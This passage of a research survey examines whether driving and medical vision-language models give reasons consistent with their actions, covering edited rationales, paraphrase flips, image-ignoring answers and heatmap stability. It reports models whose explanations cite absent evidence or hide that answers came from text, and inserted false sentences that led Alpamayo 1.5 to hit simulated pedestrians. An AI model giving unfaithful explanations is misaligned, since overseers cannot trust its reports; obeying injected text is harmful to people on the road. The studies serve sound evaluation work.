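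### What a fifth of the camera effect means

The 19.5% for Alpamayo 1.5 corresponds to an average movement of 0.64 m. Whether that is small depends on how the stated reason was edited. If the edit changes a nudge of 0.75 m left to one of 0.75 m right, the paths that fully match the two reasons are never more than 1.5 m apart, so 0.64 m would be a large part of the full change.

Changing "stop" to "proceed" should have a far larger effect. A car that continues at 10 m/s and one that brakes to a halt at 2.5 m/s² are about 16 m apart on average over 6.4 seconds. An average movement of 0.64 m is 4% of that. It could come from a slight shift in every path, or from a complete change in one scene out of 25 and no change in the rest. The share of scenes in which the manoeuvre changed would be easier to interpret than an average distance.

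The measure also has limits. With blank cameras, the models still had the car's recent motion, so their paths moved only 2.4 to 3.3 m. A low percentage isn't necessarily bad for safety either. If the cameras show a pedestrian and the inserted text describes a clear road, a good planner should ignore the text.

### Removing the object that the reason cites

Manalu and colleagues also changed the scene and let the models write new reasons. They found the object named as important in a model's reason, such as a stopped truck, and erased it from every camera view with an image editor that also removes shadows and reflections. People checked the results and discarded scenes with visible traces of the object. This left 157 objects for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

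The new reasons never treated the missing object as still present. On this test, all three models' explanations tracked the images.

The path didn't always change when the stated reason did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation was that it was nudging right because a stopped truck blocked the left side of the lane. With the truck erased, the explanation changed to nudging left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but the path stayed nearly the same.

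The researchers found such cases by inspection and gave examples rather than a rate, so the mismatch does happen, but we don't know how often. An unchanged path can also be correct, since removing one obstacle doesn't always change the best route.

### Stated side and actual side

Manalu and colleagues also ran a check that, unlike those two tests, altered nothing. They took every scene in which a model's stated reason specified a move to the left or right and checked which side of the car's initial heading the path ended on.

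| Model | Paths that ended on the stated side | Gap between the median endpoints for "left" and "right" |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA (DriveLM) | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| Alpamayo R1 | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's paths almost always matched its stated reasons, even though editing those reasons had made little difference to the paths. The two must therefore agree mainly because they share a source, such as the images or the driving instruction the model receives.

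*VLADriveBench* also found that ORION's stated intentions usually matched its actions, although the meaning of inserted text didn't affect its driving. In simulated drives, ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed agreed with its action in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. But when the researchers inserted a text that made ORION slow down, shuffling the words made no difference, and repeating the word "depicts" slowed the car even more. Text about stopping for a pedestrian made ORION plan a slightly longer path.

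In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a critic called Pinocchio to score stated reasons. They found that reinforcement learning often improved Alpamayo's paths in scenes where its reasons had not improved.

The Alpamayo results are no better than chance, but this may not mean that the model ignores the meaning of its reasons, because an endpoint is a poor test of a small movement on a curved road. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a car that stays in its lane for 60 m ends about 3.6 m to one side of its initial heading (60² ÷ 1,000). A nudge of about a metre in the other direction would still leave it on the same side.

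*Drive the Thoughts* includes a real example from Alpamayo 1.5. The model's stated reason was to nudge left around a trash bin, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 m right of the centre to 0.54 m left of it. The endpoint test would still count this as a contradiction, because the lane bent to the right and the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the initial heading.

When Claude Opus 5.5 used raw coordinates to judge whether driving paths matched the stated reasons for them, it rejected 15 of 74 pairs that human annotators had accepted. When given positions relative to the lane instead, it rejected only four.

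An endpoint also misses a nudge that finishes before the trajectory ends. A car that moves around a parked truck and returns to the middle of its lane within 6.4 seconds ends up where it would have been without the nudge. AutoVLA's endpoints were 7 m apart, so its stated directions probably referred mostly to turns and lane changes, which an endpoint captures well. If so, the table partly compares two kinds of manoeuvre.

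Bends in the road don't fully explain Alpamayo 1.5's result. They should affect left and right nudges about equally, so real nudges that lasted to the end of the path should still leave a gap of a metre or more between the left and right medians. But there are only 155 paths, and the shape of the road scatters them, so chance could hide a gap of that size.

Human judgements are more favourable. In *Drive the Thoughts*, annotators excluded Alpamayo 1.5's false, unsafe or illogical reasons, then compared the remaining 100 with the accompanying paths and found that 74 matched. The exclusions removed 26 of the 42 lane changes, and 61 of the 100 remaining reasons involved keeping to the lane, which is easier to match than a sideways movement. The true rate for left and right movements probably lies between the two studies' figures. Finding it would require applying the lane-relative measurement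 to the scenes that Manalu and colleagues used.

### Do the models know which objects matter?

A reason could steer the path and still name the wrong cause. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, tested whether models can tell which objects affect the car. They sorted the visible objects in 850 recorded scenes into three groups:

- **Active** objects affect the car now. Without the object during the previous two seconds, the car's speed, acceleration or heading would have been different.
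- **Dormant** objects don't affect the car but could do so within half a second through one physically possible change.
- **Distractors** are visible but do neither.

For a car crossing a junction on green, the traffic light is active. A pedestrian waiting by the crosswalk is dormant because they would matter if they stepped into the road. A car parked on the shoulder is a distractor.

The researchers wrote 7,285 questions about such scenes, including what the car would do if the light turned red and whether it would have stopped without a particular object. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the underlying labels, and people corrected them in 46% of the scenes. An independent check of 365 questions found three errors.

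Cosmos-Reason-2, which is not a driving model, did best of the 13 models, with 70.6% of its answers correct. Guessing would score 45.8%. The best driving model, ImpromptuVLA, scored 69.3%, and Alpamayo 1.5 scored 36.9%. Alpamayo's below-chance score suggests problems with the format of its answers as well as their content, since any answer the grading program couldn't read counted as wrong. On average, the driving models scored 6.8 percentage points lower on distractors than on active objects, so they tended to mistake merely visible objects for active ones.

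Across 13 models, scores on the questions were almost unrelated to the accuracy of the planned paths (a correlation of −0.1). The sample is small, so this is only rough evidence, but it fits the hypothesis that explaining and planning are separate skills.

Chembu and colleagues also gave the models a text description of a change to the scene, such as a red light, and asked for a new path without changing the images. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5's path stayed the same in 34.0% of cases and moved appropriately in only 16.8%. Most of these prompts asked for a path over the previous two seconds instead of the next three, so some of the movement may be due to the unusual request.

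### Conflicting results for Alpamayo 1.5

In a smaller experiment, Chembu and colleagues inserted contradictory reasons into four models, including Alpamayo 1.5 and the driving model OpenREAD. They used one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. The five reasons called for caution near a pedestrian, emergency braking at a red light, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the path depended on the reason, the five paths should have diverged.

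With camera images available, each model's paths stayed close together when its stated reason changed. OpenREAD's paths spread apart when the researchers hid the images, and spread further when they also hid the car's recent motion. Alpamayo 1.5's paths stayed close together even with both hidden. Chembu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo 1.5's path generator never uses the stated reason.

This conflicts with the results of the edits by Manalu and colleagues and of *VLADriveBench*, which tested Alpamayo 1.5 on empty simulated roads. On one route, inserting a sentence about stopping for a stationary car shortened the distance the model planned to cover in two seconds by 0.39 m. When the researchers inserted the sentence continuously, the car had covered 20.1 m less after 5.9 seconds. This result shows that the path moved in the direction the sentence called for, which a plain measure of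 movement would not show.

| | Manalu and colleagues | *VLADriveBench* | Chembu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 recorded driving events | Two empty simulated routes, several runs each | One recorded scene |
| Inserted text | Edited versions of the model's own sentence | New sentences in the model's usual style | Five reasons for different manoeuvres |
| Measure | Average movement beyond a paraphrase | Planned distance after two seconds | Visible spread of the plotted paths |
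| Result | 0.48 to 0.64 m | 0.33 to 0.39 m shorter for stopping, 0.08 to 0.23 m longer for accelerating | No effect |

The number of scenes could account for much of the gap. The average effect can be 0.64 m even if many individual scenes show no effect, so a single scene without one doesn't rule out that average. The measures also differ. A half-metre shift along the direction of travel is hard to see on a plot of a path tens of metres long, but a left turn or an emergency stop would be obvious.

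The strength of the visual evidence probably matters too. *VLADriveBench* placed an obstacle on the simulated road and inserted a sentence saying the road was clear. Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, but always stopped for a car blocking the lane. Without the false sentence, it stopped every time. A clearly visible green light might similarly outweigh an inserted sentence saying the light is red.

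The simulator's unfamiliar images may also have exaggerated the effect in that study, because NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real driving. But Manalu and colleagues found an effect on real recordings in the model's own format, so the simulator can't fully explain it.

None of this explains why the reasons had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5's path when it had no images or record of its motion, which is when the text should have had the most influence. One possibility is that the model produces meaningless paths without its usual inputs. Another is that the inserted text never reached the path generator, which reads stored internal representations of the sentence rather than its words. *VLADriveBench* rebuilt those representations for each new sentence. A test that changed the words but kept the old representations would find no effect under any condition.

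Researchers could check for this by inserting a sentence known to change Alpamayo 1.5's path, such as the one about the stationary car. Until they do, the positive results deserve more weight because they come from two independent teams and many more runs, and the effect is in the right direction. Alpamayo 1.5 is therefore a partial exception to the decoupling hypothesis, while AutoVLA and ORION largely fit it.

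### Why reasons and paths change together in fog

Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that Alpamayo R1's paths moved much farther when degraded images changed its explanation. This seems to conflict with the result that the stated reason only weakly influences the path, but both results can hold if the degraded images disturbed both the explanation and the path.

A rough comparison of the two studies, which both tested Alpamayo R1 on recordings from the same dataset, supports this account. With degraded images, the path moved about 2.2 m more per point when the explanation changed than when it didn't. When Manalu and colleagues changed only the text, the mistake edit moved the path by 0.48 m and the other two changes of meaning moved it by about 0.1 m or less. Changing the text alone therefore reproduced at most about a fifth of the 2.2 m difference. The inserted reasons weren't the ones the model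 writes in fog, so the true share could be higher or lower.

Swapping the stated reasons between clean and foggy images of the same scene would directly measure whether the driving follows the reason. Researchers could save the sentence the model writes for each image, then have it plan a path from each of the four combinations of image and sentence. If the path depends mostly on the image, the fog changes the reason and the path separately. If it depends mostly on the sentence, the path follows from the reason, and correcting the reason would also correct the path.

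## Do medical imaging models hold to one account of a scan when the wording changes?

Many medical vision-language models change their answers when someone rewords a question about the same scan. In the largest test so far, a single rewording of a yes-or-no question about a chest X-ray flipped between 3% and 37% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of this evidence is about answers, because few studies compare the reasons models give for them. Some models give consistent answers only because they make little use of the scan.

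Unlike most driving planners, these models take a question as well as an image, so researchers can keep the X-ray fixed and change only the wording of the question.

### Where written explanations of X-rays come from

Kayser, Emde and colleagues (2022) released MIMIC-NLE, the first large dataset of written explanations for medical images, in *Explaining Chest X-ray Pathologies in Natural Language*. Because radiologists' time is expensive, the researchers extracted the explanations from 227,827 existing reports in MIMIC-CXR, an archive of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital.

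The researchers looked for sentences in which a radiologist justified a finding, often with a phrase such as "compatible with" or "worrisome for". A program called CheXbert identified which of 14 findings each sentence mentioned, and 12 rules separated the diagnosis from the evidence. For example, if a sentence mentions both pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue that has filled with fluid or other material), the rules treat the consolidation as evidence for the pneumonia.

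This produced 38,003 explanations. One of the researchers checked 100 of them and judged 92% correct. A clinician rated explanations from three models trained on the dataset, giving them average scores of 2.60 to 2.90 out of 5. The radiologists' sentences averaged only 3.20, partly because the clinician disagreed with some of them and partly because some referred to earlier scans.

Kayser and colleagues also measured how often a model's explanation cited exactly the same evidence as the radiologist's. Clinicians gave the lowest rating to the model with the highest score (78%). Most explanations in the dataset cite a lung opacity, a pale area on the X-ray, so a model can score well by citing one nearly every time.

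This score compares a model with a radiologist, so it doesn't show whether the model's explanations agree with each other. *WeNLEX* (2026) still lists MIMIC-NLE as the only known dataset of written explanations for chest X-ray classification. This shortage is probably one reason later consistency studies have mostly measured answers rather than explanations.

### Rewording a question about the same X-ray

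*PSF-Med* opens with an illustration in which a model answers no to "Is there a pneumothorax?" and yes to "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which makes the lung collapse. In the flip recorded from MedGemma, the answer changed from yes to no instead.

"Collapsed lung" can mean either pneumothorax or atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air. A model that detected atelectasis but no pneumothorax could therefore answer no when asked about pneumothorax and yes when asked about a collapsed lung, and both its answers and its reasons could be right.

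The benchmark has 26,850 questions about 9,785 X-rays from three datasets: MIMIC-CXR, PadChest from Spain and VinDr-CXR from Vietnam. GPT-4 wrote five or six paraphrases of each question. GPT-5-mini then kept a paraphrase only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray, which left 92,856 pairs of questions and paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 500 of these judgments and agreed with 458 (91.6%). However, no panel of clinicians formally reviewed the pairs, and both language models could misinterpret a term such as "collapsed lung" in the same way.

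The table shows how often a single paraphrase changed the answer.

| Model | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 6.7% | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 9.9% | – | 12.4% |
| MedGemma-27B | 10.6% | 17.8% | 12.4% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 11.5% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| CheXOne | 13.3% | 10.3% | 14.7% |
| RadFM | 36.8% | 27.0% | – |

The lowest rate, 3.3% on MIMIC-CXR, came from a version of MedGemma-4B that the researchers had fine-tuned for consistency. GPT-5-mini's rate was 19.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5's was 22.8%, but both answered only the 500 hardest questions, so these figures aren't comparable with the others.

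A clinician might care more about how often at least one reasonable rewording would change the answer. This rate is higher and depends on how many rewordings the researchers try. For MedGemma-4B on MIMIC-CXR, it was 12.4% for questions with three paraphrases and 18.2% for questions with five.

By this stricter count, *PSF-Med* reports rates from 8.1% for MedGemma-27B to 55.1% for RadFM on MIMIC-CXR. A stricter count of the same questions should give a higher rate, but the 8.1% is lower than the 10.6% in the table, so the two sets of figures probably come from different versions of the question set. The smaller MedGemma model is more consistent than the larger one in the table but less consistent by the stricter count, where its rate is 15.6%. The ranking of models with similar rates is therefore uncertain.

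The share of answers that flipped also depended on the kind of rewording. Replacing a term with a synonym flipped about 8% of answers, while changing how the question asked about presence or absence, such as from "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", flipped about 39%.

### What a flipped answer implies for the reason

*PSF-Med* measures only answers, but a flipped answer also affects any reason the model gives for it. Suppose a model answers yes to the pneumothorax question, explaining that the edge of the lung has pulled away from the chest wall, then answers no to an equivalent question, explaining that both lungs reach the chest wall. These reasons can't both be true of the same X-ray.

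If a model always gives a reason that supports its answer, opposite answers to equivalent questions will usually come with contradictory reasons. The flip rate is then a rough minimum for the rate of contradictory reasons. The true rate could be higher, because a model can also give contradictory reasons for the same answer, as in the stopped-car example.

The flips also raise doubts about whether any reasons the model gave would be faithful. MedGemma-4B tended to answer no to formal questions ("Is there radiographic evidence of…") and yes to casual ones ("Does this show…"). The researchers linked this to a pattern of internal activity that responds to formal language. Removing that pattern's contribution in 158 recorded flips fully reversed 23 of them and, on average, undid 45% of the shift between yes and no.

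In those 23 cases, the answer was yes or no depending on how formally the question was worded. A rationale that cited only the edge of the lung would leave this out, even if it described the X-ray correctly.

### Consistent answers that ignore the image

A model can also have a low flip rate while relying little on the image. *PSF-Med* replaced the X-rays with blank images for three models. MedGemma-27B had the lowest flip rate on these questions (9.4%), but 85.0% of its answers stayed the same without the X-ray. MedGemma-4B flipped more often (18.2%) and kept only 66.4% of its answers. CheXagent doesn't fit this pattern, since it flipped most often (28.1%) but kept more of its answers (71.2%) than MedGemma-4B.

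Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) explored this further in *Consistent but Dangerous*, using five model configurations. They sorted every case by whether the model's answer stayed the same across five paraphrases and whether it changed when they removed the image.

| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same without the image |
|---|---|---|
| **Same answer to every wording** | Ideal | Dangerous |
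| **Answer depends on the wording** | Fragile | Worst |

Suppose a model answers yes to every question about whether a patient has fluid around a lung. If eight of ten patients have the fluid, the model is right 80% of the time and never changes its answer when the question is reworded. But all ten cases count as Dangerous, because the model would also answer yes without the X-ray. If it explained each answer by citing a pale area at the base of the lung, its explanations would be consistent but false for at least some patients.

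Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad, along with three versions they had fine-tuned to answer consistently. One was a version of LLaVA-Rad, and the other two were versions of MedGemma-4B, one with changes to five of its 34 layers and one with changes to all of them. The test used 98 questions from MIMIC-CXR, about half of which had the answer yes, and 861 from PadChest, 81% of which did. LLaVA-Rad's results cover slightly fewer questions.

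| Model | MIMIC-CXR: flip rate | MIMIC-CXR: Dangerous | PadChest: flip rate | PadChest: Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.9% | 25.5% | 81.7% | 9.1% |
| MedGemma-4B, five layers tuned | 20.4% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 53.8% |
| MedGemma-4B, all layers tuned | 4.1% | 78.6% | 23.8% | 60.7% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8% | 65.4% | 1.5% | 98.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad, tuned | 21.8% | 56.4% | 25.4% | 44.7% |

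These flip rates are not typical of everyday use. The researchers call the PadChest questions a "flip bank", which is *PSF-Med*'s term for a collection of known flips. Using such questions may explain MedGemma-4B's rate of 81.7%.

Across the ten results, models with lower flip rates had more Dangerous cases (a correlation of −0.89). This is partly because every consistent case is either Ideal or Dangerous, so a lower flip rate leaves more cases that could be Dangerous.

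A fairer comparison counts every answer that stayed the same without the image, including the inconsistent ones. The correlation is then still about −0.83, but it depends heavily on the two extreme PadChest results, from the original MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad, and weakens to about −0.5 without them. The link between consistency and ignoring the image is therefore plausible but uncertain, especially since the ten results come from only two model families.

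Measuring accuracy or confidence doesn't reveal the problem. On PadChest, the version of MedGemma-4B with five tuned layers was right in 99.6% of Dangerous cases and 26.1% of Ideal ones. Dangerous answers also tended to be confident, so a filter that removed uncertain answers would keep most of them.

An answer counts as Ideal if it is stable and depends on the image, even if it is wrong. On PadChest, every model that gave any Ideal answers got most of them wrong. The published figures imply that MedGemma-4B would have answered about 98% of the PadChest questions correctly without the X-rays, compared with 42% with them. Always answering yes would score 81%, so it must have been possible to infer many of the other answers from the wording of the questions. PadChest is therefore an unusual test of whether a model can read an X-ray.

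The Dangerous label can also apply to a model that reads scans accurately. Suppose a second model reads all ten X-rays in the small example correctly but answers yes when it has no image. Its eight correct yes answers would count as Dangerous because they match the answer it gives without an image. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model with more than half its cases in that category, so their rule would flag this model even though it made no errors.

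Removing the image gives only an upper limit on how many answers ignore it, so the study also included a more informative test, which replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, who would usually lack the finding in question. Depending on the model and dataset, 78% to 97% of Dangerous answers stayed the same, compared with 26% to 77% of Ideal ones. A model that read the X-rays well should have changed many of its yes answers, so most of the Dangerous cases are probably labeled correctly.

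*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model only to agree across paraphrases made it give the same answer to every question.

### Tissue slides and skin photographs

The same problems occur outside radiology. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing changed 8% to 23% of answers, but accuracy didn't measurably change because the new errors and new correct answers roughly cancelled out. *PathLang* (2026) tested nine pathology and biomedical models and also found instability under paraphrases that kept the clinical meaning.

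Of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested for rewording, SlideChat was the most stable, but it still changed a quarter of its answers when only the sentence introducing the question changed. SlideChat answered 74.8% of questions correctly with the slide and 74.4% without it. The language model it was built from scored only 43.5% without slides, so SlideChat apparently learned to guess the answers from patterns in its training questions. Ignoring the image can make a model's answers more consistent, but rewording the question can still change them.

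Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders*, examined explanations as well as answers. They showed MedGemma-4B photographs of skin conditions, and it misdiagnosed a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Its explanation cited a "pearly or waxy" lesion that wasn't in the photograph. When the researchers covered the lesion in another photograph, the model gave the same wrong diagnosis and the same kind of explanation.

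The researchers then covered the lesions in 200 photographs, and the model still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them. Asking the model to describe the lesion before giving a diagnosis reduced this to 28%. These cases show that an explanation can stay consistent even when its evidence is covered. But the researchers present the explanations as examples and don't report how often the wording or the cited features stayed the same.

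### When the patient's record outweighs the scan

In a hospital, a model might receive a patient's records along with the scan, and the records can also change its answer. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, asked models whether chest X-rays were normal or abnormal, using a balanced set of 1,000 cases. They then replaced either the text or the X-ray with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis. In both cases, they still counted the original patient's label as the correct answer.

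| Model | Matching text and X-ray | Text replaced | X-ray replaced | Text only | X-ray only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 18% | 82% | 83% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 17% | 82% | 83% | 68% |
| MedGemma | 76% | 28% | 72% | 81% | – |

The models almost always followed the text. This is somewhat reasonable, because GPT-5 was right more often with the text alone than with the X-ray alone. A person might also trust a radiologist's report over their own impression of the X-ray. In one place, the paper describes the text as the radiologist's report, which would state the findings outright, but in another it describes the text as the patient's clinical history.

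However, a model that follows the text can't reliably catch errors in the text. If the model also explained its decision by describing the X-ray, the explanation would hide that the decision came from the text.

In a second experiment, Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented reports about unrelated matters, such as a knee X-ray or a brain scan. This is closer to a consistency test, because the added text should not have changed the answers. With five reports, accuracy fell from 79% to 66% for LLaVA 1.5 and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost only one or two percentage points.

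The same two models were also the most consistent across four equivalent prompts in this experiment, with kappas of about 0.95 and 0.96. LLaVA 1.5 had a kappa of 0.23, so its decision often depended on the wording. These results suggest that stronger general models are less sensitive to wording, but they cover only the choice between normal and abnormal, not the reasons for it.

### Changing one clinical detail in the reasoning

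In the driving studies, changing the meaning of a model's stated reason often had little effect on the path. Bhowal, Gir Mahanta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B, in *Position, Not Provenance*. They used VQA-RAD, a set of questions that clinicians wrote about X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans.

Each model first answered a question and gave its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as the side of the body or whether a finding was present, and identified the answer the edited version implied. The researchers kept only edits that implied a different answer. They gave the edited text back to the original model both as labelled evidence in the prompt and as if the model had just written it and had only to complete the answer.

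| Answers that followed the edit | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Text labelled as evidence | 33.3% | 55.9% |
| Text inserted as the model's own reasoning | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Inserted edits to presence or absence | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Inserted edits to left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

A harmless paraphrase inserted the same way changed only 3.3% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 0.5% of MedGemma's, so the models were responding to the changed meaning. The effect of changed meaning is much stronger here than in most driving models. One likely reason is that a medical answer is the next few words after the reasoning, whereas a planned path also depends on the cameras and the car's recent motion. If so, contradictory reasoning about a scan would often lead to contradictory answers.

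The result partly reflects how little reasoning there was to edit. LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged about 11 words, and one published example is "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". That sentence already answers a question about whether the heart is enlarged, so a model that changes its answer to match an edit to the sentence may only be copying a conclusion.

Edits to left and right are a better test in this respect, because the model has to compare the stated side with the side in the question. Both models followed these edits less often than edits to presence or absence. The samples were small (29 cases for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma), but the result suggests that a model's answer could contradict the side stated in its reasoning.

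The way the prompt presented the text also affected the answers. LLaVA-Med adopted the new answer in 16.0% of cases when the prompt labelled the edited text "your own earlier finding", compared with 34.3% when the label was "evidence". MedGemma showed no such difference. But when the researchers showed it its own unedited reasoning as evidence, with the same scan and question, 75 of its 521 yes-or-no answers switched between correct and incorrect, and its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 71.8%.

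Both models followed the edited evidence more often without the image, and MedGemma's rate rose from 55.9% to 68.3%. The image had therefore kept some answers from changing. GPT-4o-mini decided what each edit implied, and no clinicians checked its judgments, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the differences between conditions.

### Comparing the stated evidence itself

*Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (Khoramfar, Dousti and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing the reasons models give. It tested four models on brain MRI scans from 90 patients. Half had glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, and half had metastases, which spread there from elsewhere in the body. Each model had to give a diagnosis, list the image slices that showed the lesion and name the side of the brain it was on.

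The researchers then reworded the prompt or reversed the order of the slices, without changing any of the images. The table covers T2 scans, one of the two types they used. A swapped side means the model changed its answer from left to right or from right to left.

| Model | Reworded: new diagnosis | Reworded: side swapped | Reversed: new diagnosis | Reversed: side swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
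| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.9% | 9.1% | 14.4% | 20.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 5.6% | 2.5% | 16.7% | 6.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 27.8% | 6.8% | 48.9% | 11.4% |

A lesion on only the left side can't also be on only the right, so these swaps are contradictions about a scan. GPT-5.4 swapped sides about as often as it changed its diagnosis when the prompt changed, and more often when the slices were in reverse order. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed many diagnoses but never swapped sides. The consistency of a model's answers therefore poorly predicts how often it will contradict itself about the evidence.

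The side is a claim about the evidence, but it isn't a reason to choose one diagnosis over the other, since either kind of tumour can occur on either side. The slices the model cites are closer to a reason. Khoramfar and colleagues measured their overlap with the slices two neuroradiologists had marked, dividing the number of slices on both lists by the number on at least one. When they reversed the order in which the prompt named the two diagnoses, MedGemma-27B changed 67.8% of its diagnoses for T2 scans, but its average overlap with the experts' slices barely changed, from 0.565 to 0.567.

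The average overlap can't establish that the model kept citing the same evidence for different diagnoses, although it seems to suggest this. If the experts marked slices 8 to 11, a model that cites slices 8 and 9 the first time and 10 and 11 the second has an overlap of 0.5 both times, even though its two lists share no slices. Comparing each model's first list directly with its second would show whether the cited evidence changed.

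Few studies in radiology, pathology, dermatology or eye imaging compare free-text rationales across rewordings, repeat scans or similar patients. Researchers could adapt the tools behind MIMIC-NLE to run such a study. They could ask a model to explain its answers to two wordings of a question about the same X-ray, then use CheXbert to label each finding in the two explanations as present, uncertain or absent. A finding labelled present in one explanation and absent in the other would count as a contradiction.

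Comparing CheXbert labels would catch an explanation that first asserts consolidation and then denies it, but it would miss a finding that moved from the left lung to the right, because the labels don't record location. It would also miss evidence outside CheXbert's 14 categories. According to *WeNLEX*, about 15% of the explanations in MIMIC-NLE have no evidence label, so clinicians would still need to read a sample of the pairs.

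## Do the image regions that medical models highlight stay the same on similar scans?

A heatmap can move to a different part of a scan even when the image looks the same and the model's prediction hasn't changed. The clearest evidence comes from chest X-rays that researchers altered specifically to move the heatmap, so it doesn't show what usually happens. The few figures for ordinary image noise suggest smaller shifts.

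Researchers can produce a heatmap for almost any image classifier, including the many medical models that write no reasons at all.

### How Grad-CAM builds a heatmap

Grad-CAM, one of the most widely used heatmap methods, works in four steps:

1. The last convolutional layer of the network divides the image into a coarse grid and records how strongly each of many learned patterns appears in each cell. The grid of values for one pattern is called a feature map.
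2. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a finding would change if each value in a feature map rose slightly. It averages these gradients to get one weight per pattern.
3. In each cell, it multiplies every pattern's strength by its weight, adds the results and sets negative totals to zero.
4. It enlarges the grid to the size of the scan and overlays it in colour. In *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), a 7 × 7 grid covers an image 224 pixels wide, so each cell represents a block of 32 × 32 pixels.

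Suppose a network has only two patterns and two cells, one for each lung. Pattern A has a weight of 0.5 and strengths of 4 in the left cell and 0 in the right. Pattern B has a weight of −0.2 and strengths of 1 in the left cell and 3 in the right. The left cell gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8, and the right cell gets −0.6, which becomes zero, so the heatmap highlights only the left lung.

Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes how physicians can use such a map to check whether a model focuses on the same areas as they do or on irrelevant ones. But the map does not provide evidence independent of the model's score. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) points out that in networks that average each feature map before scoring, the map exactly divides the score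 among its cells, apart from a constant. In the example, the two cells add up to 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is the model's score for the finding without that constant.

Two heatmaps that highlight different regions contradict each other only if the reader assumes each one shows the only region the model relied on.

### Three tests that researchers often confuse

| What changes | What stays fixed | Usual name |
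|---|---|---|
| The scan, slightly | The model | Consistency, stability or robustness |
| The training run | The scan and the architecture | Repeatability |
| The architecture | The scan and the training data | Reproducibility |

Researchers can alter the scan, retrain the model or compare different architectures, but only the first tests consistency across similar inputs. Comparing retrained copies shows how much a heatmap depends on random differences in training, such as the starting weights. This matters to a hospital whose supplier updates its software. Comparing architectures shows whether different kinds of network use the same region.

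As with the equally accurate driving models, two networks can highlight different regions without either being wrong.

### Retrained copies and different architectures

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020; published in *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* in 2021) compared eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays. They trained two InceptionV3 networks and one DenseNet121 network. They compared heatmaps of the same X-ray using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines brightness, contrast and structure. SSIM is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structural similarity.

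| Comparison | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained copy, most similar method | 0.643 (XRAI) | 0.836 (XRAI) |
| Retrained copy, least similar method | 0.176 (SmoothGrad) | 0.270 (SmoothGrad) |
| Different architecture, most similar method | 0.487 (XRAI) | 0.754 (XRAI) |
| Different architecture, least similar method | 0.169 (plain gradient) | 0.184 (SmoothGrad) |
| Retrained copy of a model built to locate the disease | 0.976 | 0.802 |

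The heatmap method mattered at least as much as the change of model. Part of the gap probably comes from using SSIM, since XRAI assigns importance to whole regions and SmoothGrad to individual pixels, and speckled maps rarely match in detail. The 0.976 may also overstate the locating model's consistency, because most of each pneumothorax mask is blank. Each retraining score comes from a single pair of networks.

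Arun and colleagues also measured how well the heatmaps matched the regions that radiologists had marked, using the area under the precision-recall curve (1 is perfect). The eight methods scored 0.024 to 0.224 for pneumothorax and 0.160 to 0.519 for pneumonia, compared with 0.404 and 0.596 for the locating models. The researchers then tested one fixed map, the average of all the marked regions in the training and validation data. It scored 0.142 and 0.465, and only XRAI did significantly better. An explanation that never changes, such as this map, would get a perfect score on a consistency test.

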